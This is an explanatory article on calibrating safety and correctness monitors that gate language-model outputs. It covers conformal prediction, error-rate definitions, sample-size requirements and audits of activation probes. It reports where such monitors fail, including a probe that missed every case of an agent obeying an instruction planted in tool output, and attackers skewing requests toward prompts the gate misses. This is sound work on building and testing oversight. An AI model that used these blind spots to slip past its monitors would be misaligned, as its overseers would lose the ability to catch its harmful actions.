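# Statistical error guarantees for AI systems that resample, escalate or abstain when a monitor objects

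## What a monitor-gated system does and what calibration assumes

A monitor-gated system is a language model paired with a monitor, a program that scores each prompt or answer for risk. A fixed rule, called the gate, uses the score to determine what happens next. AI developers use such systems to prevent misuse, such as a chatbot helping with a cyberattack, but they can also hold back answers that are merely wrong. The operator usually wants to state a maximum number of errors per hundred requests, and calibration provides the justification for that number. To calibrate the system, the operator runs the monitor on cases that people have already labelled as acceptable or not (the calibration set) and uses the resulting scores to choose the gate's threshold. The mathematics comes mostly from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives error bounds from the ranking of past scores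 without assuming anything about how good the underlying model is.

### One request through the gate

For example, a company might use an assistant to answer employees' questions about its policies. Without a monitor, the assistant gets 12% of requests wrong, and the company wants to reduce that to 5%. Before calibrating, the company has to decide whether the 5% applies to all requests or only to the answers employees see. The monitor works from the model's internal activity. The company has 1,000 past requests whose answers its personnel staff have marked right or wrong, and none of these requests were used to train the monitor.

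An employee asks how many days of unused leave carry over into next year, and the model drafts the answer "ten." The monitor gives the draft a score, say 0.31, where higher means riskier. The gate compares that score with its threshold and takes one of four actions. It can release the answer. It can resample, in which case the model drafts a new answer and the monitor scores that one instead. The new answer may differ because language models usually choose their words partly at random. It can escalate the case to a more reliable and more expensive alternative, such as a larger model or a person in the personnel office. Or it can abstain and tell the employee that it has no answer.

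Commercial systems already do most of this. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, screens every exchange with a lightweight classifier and escalates what it flags to a stronger one. A first-stage alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal, so the first classifier can be allowed more false alarms. The same alarm can lead to different actions in different products. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), when the misalignment monitor on its Astra model pauses a task, users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review the action before it continues (escalation), while a task run through the API stops (abstention).

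Some gates draw the second answer from a weaker model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 hands certain flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and at launch the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a related arrangement in which users can retry a prompt on a lower-capability model. Systems also abstain in different ways. In the experiments in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a monitor looks for requests that lack necessary information. When it fires on a single question, the system returns a fixed refusal, and when it fires during a conversation, the model asks one clarifying question.

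### Where the score comes from

The policy assistant's monitor is a linear probe. While a language model processes text it computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word), a long list of numbers called activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the simplest form: multiply each token's activations $x_j$ by a learned list of weights $w$, and average over the $n$ tokens,

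$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j .$$

Training a probe means finding weights that separate good cases from bad ones. Probes are attractive because they cost little to run. As *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) points out, the model computes the activations anyway. For detecting cyber misuse, Kramár and colleagues' best probes, somewhat more elaborate than this one, performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Probes can also detect correctness, which is what the policy assistant needs. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained them to predict whether a mathematics solution would turn out right while the model was still writing it.

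The gate can also use other signals. Token probabilities are the model's estimates of how likely each next token was, and an unusually low one suggests uncertainty. To measure agreement among repeated samples, the system asks the model the same question several times and counts how often the answers match, which takes more compute than generating one answer. An external verifier is a separate model that takes the question and answer and estimates the probability that the answer is acceptable.

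These signals are not equally good. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared an external verifier with token probabilities on solutions to mathematics problems from Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. With the gate set to allow false alarms on about 30% of correct solutions, the verifier caught more than 90% of the incorrect ones and the token probabilities caught about half. Combining signals may help. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that the errors of a probe and an external classifier are more independent than those of two external classifiers, so one more often catches what the other misses.

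### Exchangeability and the rank argument

A score of 0.31 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of past cases, and that comparison is fair only under an assumption called exchangeability.

A collection of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint probability unchanged. For example, if you draw twenty slips numbered 1 to 20 from a hat, one at a time, every order is equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. They are not independent, because once the 20 is drawn, no later slip can be a 20. Independent draws from one unchanging source are also exchangeable, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) treats both as special cases. For the policy assistant, calibration assumes that the 1,000 labelled requests and the next request are exchangeable. Even a new leave policy that took effect after the labelling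 would put that assumption in doubt.

Now let the first nineteen slips be calibration scores and the last one the score of a new request. By symmetry, the last slip is equally likely to take any of the twenty places in the ranking, so it is the highest with probability 1/20. If the gate's threshold is the highest of the nineteen calibration scores, the new score exceeds it exactly 5% of the time. This result depends only on the order of the scores, not their values, so it holds for any monitor.

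In general, sort $n$ calibration scores and write $S_{(k)}$ for the $k$-th smallest. A new score exceeds $S_{(k)}$ only if it takes one of the top $n+1-k$ places among the $n+1$ scores. With no ties, therefore,

$$P\left(S_{\text{new}} > S_{(k)}\right) = \frac{n+1-k}{n+1},$$

and ties can only lower this probability. To keep it at or below a chosen level $\alpha$, take $k$ to be $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With fewer than nineteen scores and $\alpha$ = 5%, this $k$ is larger than $n$, and the only gate that can promise the 5% is one that never flags anything. The procedure is known as split conformal prediction, "split" because one part of the data builds the score and a separate part sets the threshold.

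If the company sorts all 1,000 scores, it controls only how many requests the gate flags, which is not an error rate. To control an error rate, it has to use the labels and sort the scores of correct and wrong answers separately. Suppose 880 of the 1,000 answers were correct. If the company sets the threshold at the 837th smallest of those 880 scores, a new correct answer exceeds it with probability 44/881, just under 5%. This bounds the false alarm rate, the probability that the gate flags an acceptable answer. The 120 wrong answers can be used to bound the missed detection rate, the probability that the gate passes a wrong answer. If the gate flags everything at or above the sixth-lowest of their scores, a new wrong answer scores below that threshold with probability 6/121, also just under 5%. A target for wrong answers that reach employees depends on the score and the label together, so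 it requires an extension of the rank argument called conformal risk control.

All of this fails if the calibration cases also helped to build the score, because a monitor looks better on cases it was trained on than on new ones. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) reports such a failure. Its gate, fixed in advance, was meant to allow at most 10% error among accepted decisions, but the error rate on fresh cases was 14%. A later analysis in the paper traced the miss to using the same 1,000 decisions twice, once to fit a curve that converts raw confidence into a probability and once to choose the threshold. The curve had already pushed errors in those decisions below the threshold, so the error rate among accepted decisions looked too low. Even on the calibration data, the upper confidence limit for the error rate was 11.6%, already above the target.

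### Average and high-probability guarantees

The rank argument averages over the randomness in both the next request and the calibration set, but a company calibrates once and then keeps the resulting threshold.

Suppose now that the scores in the nineteen-score gate are independent draws from one large population. If all nineteen calibration scores fall in the lower 90% of that population, the threshold is too low, and more than 10% of new scores will exceed it. This happens with probability $0.9^{19}$, or about 13.5%. About one company in seven using such a gate would therefore run at more than double its stated rate, even though the average across all such companies would be exactly 5%.

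More calibration data narrows the spread of the realised rate. For independent scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that this rate follows a Beta distribution, a standard bell-like curve on the interval from 0 to 1. With the policy assistant's 880 correct answers, the mean is just under 5% and the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. Most calibration sets would give the company a rate between 3.5% and 6.5%, and a little under half would give a rate above 5%.

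The company can get a stronger guarantee by picking a second number, $\delta$, and requiring a threshold whose true error rate is at most $\alpha$ for all but a fraction $\delta$ of possible calibration sets. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, does this by moving to a stricter rank. For the 880 correct answers, with $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the threshold moves from the 44th-highest score to the 34th-highest. The false alarm rate then averages about 3.9%, so the gate uses less of its 5% allowance and catches fewer wrong answers. In experiments by Schirmer and colleagues, the average-guarantee monitor likewise detected more incorrect solutions than the high-probability version of the same rule. They suggest the stricter version where a single violation would have serious consequences and there are many calibration cases.

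Gao's rule also needs a minimum amount of data. Even a threshold at the highest calibration score is too low if every score falls in the lower 95% of the population, which for $m$ independent scores has probability $0.95^m$. This probability first drops below 5% at $m$ = 59, so the rule sets no threshold with fewer than 59 independent acceptable cases. One of Gao's test settings had 23, fewer than the 29 needed even for a 10% limit.

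The high-probability guarantee needs more than exchangeability, as the hat example shows. Once nineteen slips are out, the twentieth is no longer random, and it exceeds the threshold only if it is the 20. The average error rate is still exactly 1 in 20, but the error rate given the calibration set is always either 0 or 100%, and a bigger hat does not change this. Angelopoulos and colleagues and Gao therefore require independent cases for the high-probability guarantee, although exchangeable ones are enough for the average. Vladimir Vovk proved a high-probability bound for split conformal prediction with independent data in 2012. According to *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022), which studied the alternatives, no earlier finite-sample result of this kind was known for any other distribution-free method.

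### What calibration does to a poor monitor

Calibration compensates for a poor monitor by making the gate withhold more answers, but it does not make the monitor more accurate. If a random number generator replaced the probe, its scores would still be exchangeable, so the rank argument and every bound above would still hold. However, to reduce wrong answers from 12% to 5% of all requests, the gate would have to withhold about 58% of answers, right or wrong, and 12% of the answers it released would still be wrong. A perfect monitor would reach the same target by withholding answers to only 7% of requests, all of them wrong.

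Real probes fall somewhere in between, and the usual measure of their quality, AUROC, can mislead about where. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Gao tested whether a probe could predict if an AI agent would carry out a malicious instruction it had just met, hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but at the threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instruction. Gao's plan had called for at least 40 such cases, so the zero is better read as a warning than as a measured detection rate. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss these cases because AUROC averages over every pair of good and bad cases, while a gate with a 5% false alarm budget depends on how many bad cases score above nearly all the good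 ones.

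## Choosing the error rate and the unit it applies to

The company wants at most 5% errors from its policy assistant, but "5% errors" can mean at least four different things. Suppose it runs 1,000 new requests through a gate that, to keep the arithmetic simple, only releases or withholds each draft. Its personnel staff then check every draft, including those withheld from employees.

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
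|---|---|---|---|
| Correct drafts | 836 | 44 | 880 |
| Wrong drafts | 48 | 72 | 120 |
| Total | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |

### Four error rates from one table

| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate: correct drafts that the gate withholds | 44 / 880 | 5.0% |
| Missed detection rate: wrong drafts that the gate releases | 48 / 120 | 40.0% |
| Released-and-wrong rate: requests that end in a wrong released answer | 48 / 1,000 | 4.8% |
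| Selective risk: released answers that are wrong | 48 / 884 | 5.4% |

The same gate meets a 5% target for false alarms and for the released-and-wrong rate, narrowly misses it for selective risk, and misses it by a wide margin for missed detections.

The released-and-wrong rate measures errors as a share of all requests, while selective risk measures them as a share of the answers employees see. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, call the released-and-wrong rate "generalized risk" and prefer it for comparing whole systems. They consider selective risk more useful for telling a patient how far to trust a prediction the system has already accepted. The released-and-wrong rate equals selective risk multiplied by the share of requests answered (here 5.4% × 88.4% = 4.8%), so it can never exceed selective risk.

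Withholding more answers can never raise the released-and-wrong rate, but it can raise selective risk. If a stricter gate withheld another 84 of the company's drafts, all of them correct, the released-and-wrong rate would stay at 4.8%, but selective risk would rise to 48/800, or 6%.

The released-and-wrong rate and selective risk also depend on how often the model's drafts are wrong. Suppose a confusing new policy doubles the share of wrong drafts from 12% to 24%, and the gate still withholds 5% of correct drafts and 60% of wrong ones. The false alarm and missed detection rates stay the same, but the released-and-wrong rate doubles to 9.6% and selective risk rises to 11.7%.

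Selective risk is nearly useless for preventing misuse. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, a gate that releases everything has a selective risk of only 0.01%. The operator needs a bound on missed detections. A bound on false alarms is not a substitute, because a gate that never flags anything has no false alarms.

A target for selective risk also has a minimum price, which Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses as a feasibility check before any calibration. Let $\mu$ be the share of drafts that are wrong, $\alpha$ the target and $p$ the share of requests answered. At most $\alpha p$ of the wrong drafts can be among the released answers, and the withheld share $1-p$ has to hold the rest. So $\mu \le \alpha p + (1-p)$, which rearranges to

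$$1-p \;\ge\; \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the policy assistant this is 7.4% of requests, and no monitor can do better. The five smaller models in Kotte's study got an average of 80% of the factual questions in Natural Questions wrong, so a 10% target there means withholding at least 78% of answers.

### What counts as one case

All of these rates count single answers. An employee may ask ten questions in a session, though, and an AI agent may take dozens of steps on one task. If the monitor scores every step and any alarm stops the task, a harmless task gets through only when all of its $n$ steps do. With a false alarm rate of $p$ per step and independent alarms, that has probability $(1-p)^n$, so

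$$P(\text{at least one false alarm}) = 1-(1-p)^n .$$

At 5% per step, this comes to 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten and 64.2% over twenty. Retries compound in a similar way.

Alarms within one task are rarely independent. A harmless task about network security might trigger the monitor at every step, while most other tasks never trigger it. If alarms always cluster like this, a 5% alarm rate per step stops only 5% of harmless ten-step tasks. If no task has more than one alarm, the same rate stops 50% of them. Gao shows that for $n$ steps with a per-step rate of $p$, the task-level rate can lie anywhere between $p$ and $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger). Labelling more steps will not narrow this range unless the operator also records which steps belong to the same task.

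The remedy is to calibrate on the operational unit, which is the unit on which the operator wants to count errors. For false alarms on tasks, each harmless task's calibration score is the highest score among its steps, and the rank argument then applies to tasks. This has two drawbacks. If 100 tasks have ten steps each, the 1,000 steps yield only 100 calibration cases. The threshold also rises, because the highest of ten scores is usually larger than a typical one.

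Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, calibrated their monitor on whole tasks. It watches an agent operating a desktop computer, adds up signs of trouble across steps, and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. They set the threshold using only successful runs, so that at most 10% of successful tasks would trigger an alarm. In their tests, 6.6% did, and the monitor caught 42.3% of failed tasks, though no guarantee covers that detection rate.

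Detection rates tend to be higher per task than per step, because a task with several bad steps gives the monitor several chances to catch one. False alarm rates also tend to be higher per task. Reporting detection per task and false alarms per step therefore makes the monitor look better on both measures.

Even with the unit fixed, a false alarm rate can be averaged in more than one way. Suppose nine harmless sessions have ten steps each and no alarms, and a tenth has 110 steps and eleven alarms. The false alarm rate is 5.5% over all 200 steps, but the average of the ten per-session rates is 1%, and the share of sessions with any alarm is 10%. *ConfGuard* (2026), which monitors language-model agents that schedule machine maintenance, reports false alarms both pooled over all time windows and averaged over machines. Its theorem bounds only the average over machines, so an operator with a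 few long-running machines could see a pooled rate above the bound without contradicting the theorem.

### How many labelled cases a threshold needs

Once the unit is fixed, the operator can work out how many labelled units the guarantee requires. Put the threshold at the $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores from independent acceptable units. The true false alarm rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if that threshold sits too low, which means that at least $k$ of the $n$ scores fell in the lower $1-\alpha$ of the population. Each score does so with probability $1-\alpha$, so the chance of a bad threshold is at most

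$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}(1-\alpha)^{j}\alpha^{\,n-j}.$$

This is smallest at $k=n$, where the threshold is the highest score and only one term remains. Keeping that term at or below $\delta$ gives the general form of the 59-case minimum:

$$(1-\alpha)^n \le \delta, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n \ge \frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

At 95% confidence, the minimum number of acceptable units rises from 59 for a 5% false alarm rate to 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, derived this requirement for classifiers in general. They also tested the simpler method of picking the threshold that flags at most 5% of the calibration cases. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, only about half of the thresholds had a true rate below 5%.

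With exactly 59 units, the threshold has to be the highest score, so one harmless but odd case can raise it above the scores of nearly all bad cases. The operator needs at least 93 units to use the second-highest score instead.

The same formula applies to missed detections, but it counts only bad units, which are often scarce. The policy assistant's 120 wrong drafts are enough for a 5% bound at 95% confidence but not for a 1% bound. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) gives a medical example of limiting missed cases of mesothelioma, a rare cancer, where the data held 31 cases and 59 were needed. The paper avoids this minimum by assuming a particular statistical model for the scores. This is reasonable when the model fits, but the guarantee then depends on the model being right.

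### Gao's audit of activation monitors

In four settings, Gao applied these requirements to monitors that read a model's activations. The table gives results for the version that combines activations with features of the visible text. Gao used calibration data to set every threshold at 95% confidence, then ran each monitor on separate test data.

| Setting | What the monitor predicts | Acceptable calibration units | AUROC | Detected at the 5% threshold | False alarms / detected at the 10% threshold |
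|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | whether a prompt is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64.2% | 2.3% / 74.2% |
| LASR | whether the model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 71.9% | 9.1% / 78.2% |
| AgentDojo | whether an agent will carry out a planted instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 2.6% | 20.0% / 57.9% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | whether a web agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold |

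Gao had required 80% detection at both thresholds, and no setting reached it. The activations helped in some cases. On Models Under Pressure, a monitor that used only the text caught 37.8% of high-stakes prompts at the 5% threshold, while the combined monitor caught 64.2%.

The AgentDojo results are the worst. The probe that had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of 38 bad cases was a secondary monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request. Its AUROC measures how well it ranked single attempts, whereas alarms were counted on cases of ten attempts each. The main activation probe caught only two of the 38. The 10% threshold also let through too many false alarms, with the main probe raising them on 14 of 75 acceptable cases (18.7%) and the combined monitor on 15 (20.0%). If the calibration and test cases had come from the same source, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would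 have been about 0.2%, so the two sets probably differed, even though Gao had fixed the model, the probe and the threshold in advance. The text-only monitor also reached 20.0%, which suggests that activations were not the cause.

With only 38 cases, zero detections would be compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 9%, even if the cases were independent. They may not be, because they all involve one type of attack on one small model (Qwen2.5-7B) in four groups of simulated applications. The result is therefore poor evidence about how often activation probes fail, though it is good evidence that a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm.

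The ten-attempt unit suits a system that may retry a task ten times, and Gao warns against applying the results to one that runs each task once. When Gao recalibrated for single attempts, only four of the ten attempts had enough acceptable cases to set a 5% threshold. At the 10% threshold, the combined monitor's detection rate ranged from 0 to 95.7%, depending on which attempt Gao used.

Gao could not calibrate a threshold for the monitor on ST-WebAgentBench, where an agent works in customer-management software. The unit was the task template, since runs of the same template are not independent, and this left too few acceptable cases for calibration. The test data held 2,237 scored steps, but these came from only 28 acceptable templates. Without a threshold the gate raises no alarms, and Gao declined to report the resulting 0% false alarm rate as a success.

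In an exploratory analysis on LASR, Gao retrained the monitor to focus on low false alarm rates. AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% threshold rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. Gao did this after seeing the test results, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse, so the analysis doesn't establish that such retraining reliably improves monitors. It does show that the monitor with the highest AUROC can be the worse gate.

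### Errors in the labels

All four error rates depend on a person or program judging which answers are wrong, and the guarantee holds only for those judgments. In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters for systems that turn questions into SQL database queries. Their system drafts 50 queries per question, groups those that return the same result, and answers with a query from the largest group, using the size of that group as the confidence score. They calibrated a threshold on this score so that the system would release a wrong answer to at most 10% of all questions.

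Researchers usually label such answers by running the query on the benchmark's single database and comparing the result with that of a reference query. This test is lenient because two queries with different meanings can return the same table by chance. A stricter test runs both queries on dozens of databases and requires them to return matching results on every one. Liu and colleagues also asked two SQL experts to judge 1,028 answers from two models without seeing the reference query or either automatic label. The experts agreed with each other on whether the answer was right in 97.9% of cases.

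| Who or what judged the answers | XiYan-32B | Kwai-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One database (the calibration labels) | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Many databases | 13.0% | 20.3% |
| Two SQL experts | 20.0% | 17.2% |

The gate met its 10% target on both models when scored with its own labels, but by the experts' judgement it released wrong answers about twice as often as the target allowed. Stricter labels did not reliably fix this, since they gave a lower error rate than the experts did for one model and a higher rate for the other. The experts rejected 15 to 18% of the answers that the many-database test accepted, and accepted most of those it rejected.

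The reference queries cause part of the problem. For example, the reference query for the phone number of a student named Timmothy Ward searches for "timmothy" in lower case and finds nobody, so a model that returns the right number is marked wrong. Liu and colleagues estimate from a separate expert review that about 17.5% of the 508 questions have a defective reference. The expert figures in the table cover only one run of each of two models on one benchmark, so the factor of two may not apply to other tasks.

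The policy assistant's human labels can also be wrong. If personnel staff had overlooked errors in 3% of the 836 released answers they marked correct, about 25 more wrong answers would have reached employees than the labels show, and the true released-and-wrong rate would be 7.3% instead of 4.8%. An independent second check of a random sample of the released answers could reveal this, but a larger calibration set with the same labeling mistakes would not.

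### Why the rate cannot hold for every prompt

Even with perfect labels, the 5% is an average over requests. The assistant could get every question about parental leave wrong and still meet a 5% released-and-wrong target if those questions were rare enough. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions hold for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25.

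An employee would rather have a guarantee for the question at hand, but no method can give a useful one without assumptions about the data. Most prompts never recur word for word, so the calibration set almost never contains the new prompt, and the company cannot rule out from labels on other prompts that the model always gets this one wrong. To guarantee a released-and-wrong rate of 5% for every prompt, the gate would have to treat each one as if the model always got it wrong, and release its answer no more than about 5% of the time. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved this formally for prediction intervals, which are ranges meant to contain an unknown number. As Barber and colleagues restate it, an interval that is valid for almost every individual input, under any distribution, must have infinite expected length. The exception is an input that recurs, such as a sentence that hundreds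 of employees send word for word, because the company can calibrate on that sentence alone.

Barber and colleagues then asked whether a weaker guarantee would be practical, one that holds for every group making up at least 10% of cases, without naming the groups in advance. A crude way to get it is to make the overall target ten times stricter. If at most 0.5% of all requests end in a wrong released answer, no group that makes up at least a tenth of requests can have a rate above 5%. Barber and colleagues proved that for prediction intervals, essentially no method does better.

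The company can, however, control the error rate within groups it names in advance. It can sort requests into topics such as leave, expenses and benefits, and calibrate a separate threshold for each. Every topic needs its own minimum number of labelled cases, so a 5% false alarm limit at 95% confidence for ten topics takes at least 590 acceptable answers, 59 in each. The company has 880, but a rare topic could still have fewer than 59.

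Separate thresholds are worth setting when the mix of requests may change. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes a gate that is calibrated on equal numbers of easy and hard questions but then used mostly on hard ones. If the error rate were 2% on easy questions and 18% on hard ones, the average would be 10% in calibration and 14.8% once four in five questions were hard. More calibration data would not prevent this. An attacker can shift the mix much further by sending only prompts on which the gate fails. Error rates can also differ between groups when the mix stays the same. In Gao's AgentDojo test, the text-only monitor's 5% threshold produced false alarms on 2.7% of acceptable cases overall but on 14.3% of those set in the workplace chat program Slack. There were only two false alarms in total, both in Slack.

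## Setting an abstention threshold from labelled data

In its simplest version, the policy assistant's gate releases a draft if its score is below a threshold $t$ and otherwise abstains. Raising $t$ releases more answers, both right and wrong, so the company wants the highest $t$ that keeps errors within 5%. How it finds that threshold depends on whether the 5% is a share of all requests (the released-and-wrong rate) or a share of released answers (selective risk).

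### Conformal risk control for wrong releases

To bound the released-and-wrong rate, the company can use conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates, Adam Fisch, Lihua Lei and Tal Schuster introduced in 2022. Let the loss $L_i(t)$ be 1 if draft $i$ is wrong and scores below $t$, and 0 otherwise. Let $W(t)$ be the total loss over the $n$ calibration requests, which is the number of wrong answers the gate would have released. The company picks the highest $t$ for which

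$$\frac{W(t)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha .$$

With 1,000 requests and a 5% target, $W+1$ can be at most 50.05, so the gate may release up to 49 wrong answers from the calibration set. The company sorts the scores of the 120 wrong drafts and sets the threshold at the 50th lowest. The added 1 counts the next request, whose label is unknown, as a wrong draft that the gate releases, which is the worst case.

To see why this works, suppose the company also had the next request's label. It could then find the highest threshold $t^*$ at which no more than 50 of the 1,001 requests end in a wrong release. This threshold doesn't depend on which request came last. Because the requests are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of the 1,001, so the probability that it ends in a wrong release at $t^*$ is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

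The company cannot compute $t^*$, but its own threshold $\hat t$ is never higher. At $\hat t$ the calibration set contains at most 49 wrong releases and the new request can add only one, which makes at most 50, and $t^*$ is the highest threshold with that property. Monotonicity completes the argument. Lowering a threshold can turn a release into an abstention but never the reverse, so the loss on the new request cannot be larger at $\hat t$ than at $t^*$:

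$$E[L_{\text{new}}(\hat t)] \;\le\; E[L_{\text{new}}(t^*)] \;\le\; \frac{50}{1001} .$$

The same proof covers any loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as the gate gets stricter. For example, the company could count a wrong answer about parental leave as 1 and a wrong answer about the canteen as 0.1.

As with the rank argument, the 5% limit holds on average over possible calibration sets. If the company wants 95% confidence that its own threshold meets the limit, and its cases are independent, it can allow only 38 wrong releases in the calibration set instead of 49.

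### Why this does not bound selective risk

Suppose a weaker monitor must withhold many correct drafts to bring wrong releases down to 49, and the gate releases only 800 answers. The released-and-wrong rate is still 4.9%, but 6.1% of the answers employees see (49 of 800) are wrong.

The same rule does not work for selective risk, because the proof needs a loss that never rises as the gate gets stricter, and selective risk can rise. *Knowing When Not to Answer* rules out such a rise with a condition called rank-calibration, which requires the drafts in any band of scores to be wrong at least as often, on average, as all the drafts with safer scores.

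Some natural scores violate this condition badly. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, Chen and Li (2026) tested a score that sums the negative log-probabilities the model assigned to an answer's tokens. Because the sum grows with length, a long correct answer can be rated riskier than a short wrong one. On one set of mathematics problems, the score's AUROC was 0.111, far below chance, so a stricter threshold would have tended to remove correct answers first.

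Even with a rank-calibrated score, the share of released drafts that are wrong can rise and fall unevenly across thresholds in a finite sample. The strictest threshold might release 20 drafts with two wrong (10%), and a looser one 100 drafts with three wrong (3%). A search that assumes the share moves steadily in one direction can then choose the wrong threshold. Trying every threshold and keeping the highest one with an observed share below 5% favours thresholds that did well by luck.

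### Learn then test

Learn then test, which Angelopoulos, Bates and Lei developed with Emmanuel Candès and Michael Jordan, does not need monotonicity. It uses the calibration data to test the hypothesis that a given threshold is unsafe, and the company may use the threshold only if the test rejects that hypothesis.

Take a fixed threshold at which the gate releases $m$ calibration drafts, $k$ of them wrong. If the cases are independent, $k$ follows a binomial distribution. If the true selective risk were $\alpha$ or higher, the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer wrong answers would be at most

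$$p = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

The threshold passes if $p$ is at most $\delta$, the chance of error the company accepts. Equivalently, it passes if an exact upper confidence bound on the selective risk is at most $\alpha$. With 26 wrong answers among 800 released, the observed selective risk is 3.25% and $p$ is about 1%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is about 4.5%, so the threshold passes. It would still pass with 29 wrong answers but not with 30.

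The company will want to test several thresholds, and each test of an unsafe one has up to a 5% chance of passing it by mistake. Fixed-sequence testing stops these chances from adding up. The company lists its candidate thresholds before looking at the labels, usually from strictest to loosest. It tests them in that order, stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed. For the policy assistant, the results might look like this:

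| Threshold | Released | Wrong | Observed selective risk | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 3.1% | pass |
| 0.30 | 700 | 18 | 2.6% | 3.8% | pass |
| 0.40 | 800 | 26 | 3.3% | 4.5% | pass |
| 0.50 | 850 | 36 | 4.2% | 5.6% | fail |

The company sets the threshold at 0.40, so the gate would release the draft about unused leave, which scored 0.31. At 0.50 the observed selective risk is also below 5%, but 850 answers are too few to show that the true risk is below 5%.

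Each test can use the full 5% because the company can end up with an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe threshold on the list passes its test. The probability of that is at most 5%, however many thresholds come after it.

The order of testing still affects how much the company can release. A threshold that releases fewer than 59 calibration drafts cannot pass even if all of them are correct, and if it is tested first, the procedure stops without approving any threshold. The company can drop such thresholds in advance, provided it looks only at the scores and not the labels. Kotte used a rule of this kind, scanning 200 evenly spaced thresholds and skipping any that released fewer than 20 drafts.

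The alternative is to divide $\delta$ among the thresholds, called a Bonferroni correction. This allows the thresholds to be tested in any order but needs more data. For a 10% error target, 90% confidence and ten thresholds, Chen and Li calculate that certifying a threshold takes 44 released answers even if all of them are correct. A fixed sequence would need 22 in the same case.

The exact binomial bound works only when every answer is either right or wrong. If the loss is a fraction, such as the share of false claims in a response, the company needs a more general bound, and some of these are looser than others. For 26 wrong answers among 800, Hoeffding's inequality, a common choice, would give an upper bound of 7.6% instead of the exact binomial bound's 4.5%, and the threshold would fail. Kotte compared three such bounds across 716 configurations of models, tasks and scores. At strict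 targets, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 of them, a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72, and a test based on betting against the hypothesis certified 80. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) also found in *COIN* that changing the upper bound can let a question-answering system keep more acceptable answers at the same risk target.

### How much a selective-risk target costs

Kotte's minimum abstention, $(\mu-\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, holds for any distribution of requests and is 7.4% for the policy assistant. A perfect monitor achieves this minimum, rounded up to a whole draft. It withholds 74 of the 1,000 drafts, all wrong, and leaves 46 wrong answers among the remaining 926, or just under 5%. More calibration data or a tighter statistical bound cannot lower the minimum.

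The company's certified gate withholds 20% of requests, well above this minimum. Part of the difference comes from the confidence requirement, because even a perfect monitor would have to withhold 86 drafts instead of 74 to pass the binomial test with 1,000 calibration requests. Nearly all of the remaining 11.4 percentage points are correct drafts that the gate withholds because the monitor ranks them above some wrong ones. A finer list of thresholds might allow the gate to release a few of these drafts, but the main remedy is a better monitor.

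The minimum is higher when a single answer can only be partly wrong. If no loss can exceed $M$, Kotte shows that the gate must withhold at least a fraction $(\mu-\alpha)/(M-\alpha)$ of answers. Suppose the assistant filled in forms, 12% of fields were wrong on average, and no form had more than a third of its fields wrong. Withholding a form would then remove a loss of at most a third, so meeting a 5% target would require withholding at least about 25% of forms.

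A model that makes fewer mistakes has a lower minimum abstention rate. In Kotte's test of extracting names from news text, a model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 42% and would have had to withhold at least 35.6% of its outputs to meet a 10% target. For a 72-billion-parameter model with a loss of 24%, the minimum was 15.6%. Meeting the minimum did not guarantee that a threshold could be certified. Even after relaxing the target to 40%, Kotte certified a threshold for only 28% of the configurations for extracting names, 19% of those for classification and 13% of those for question answering.

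### Conformal abstention on language models

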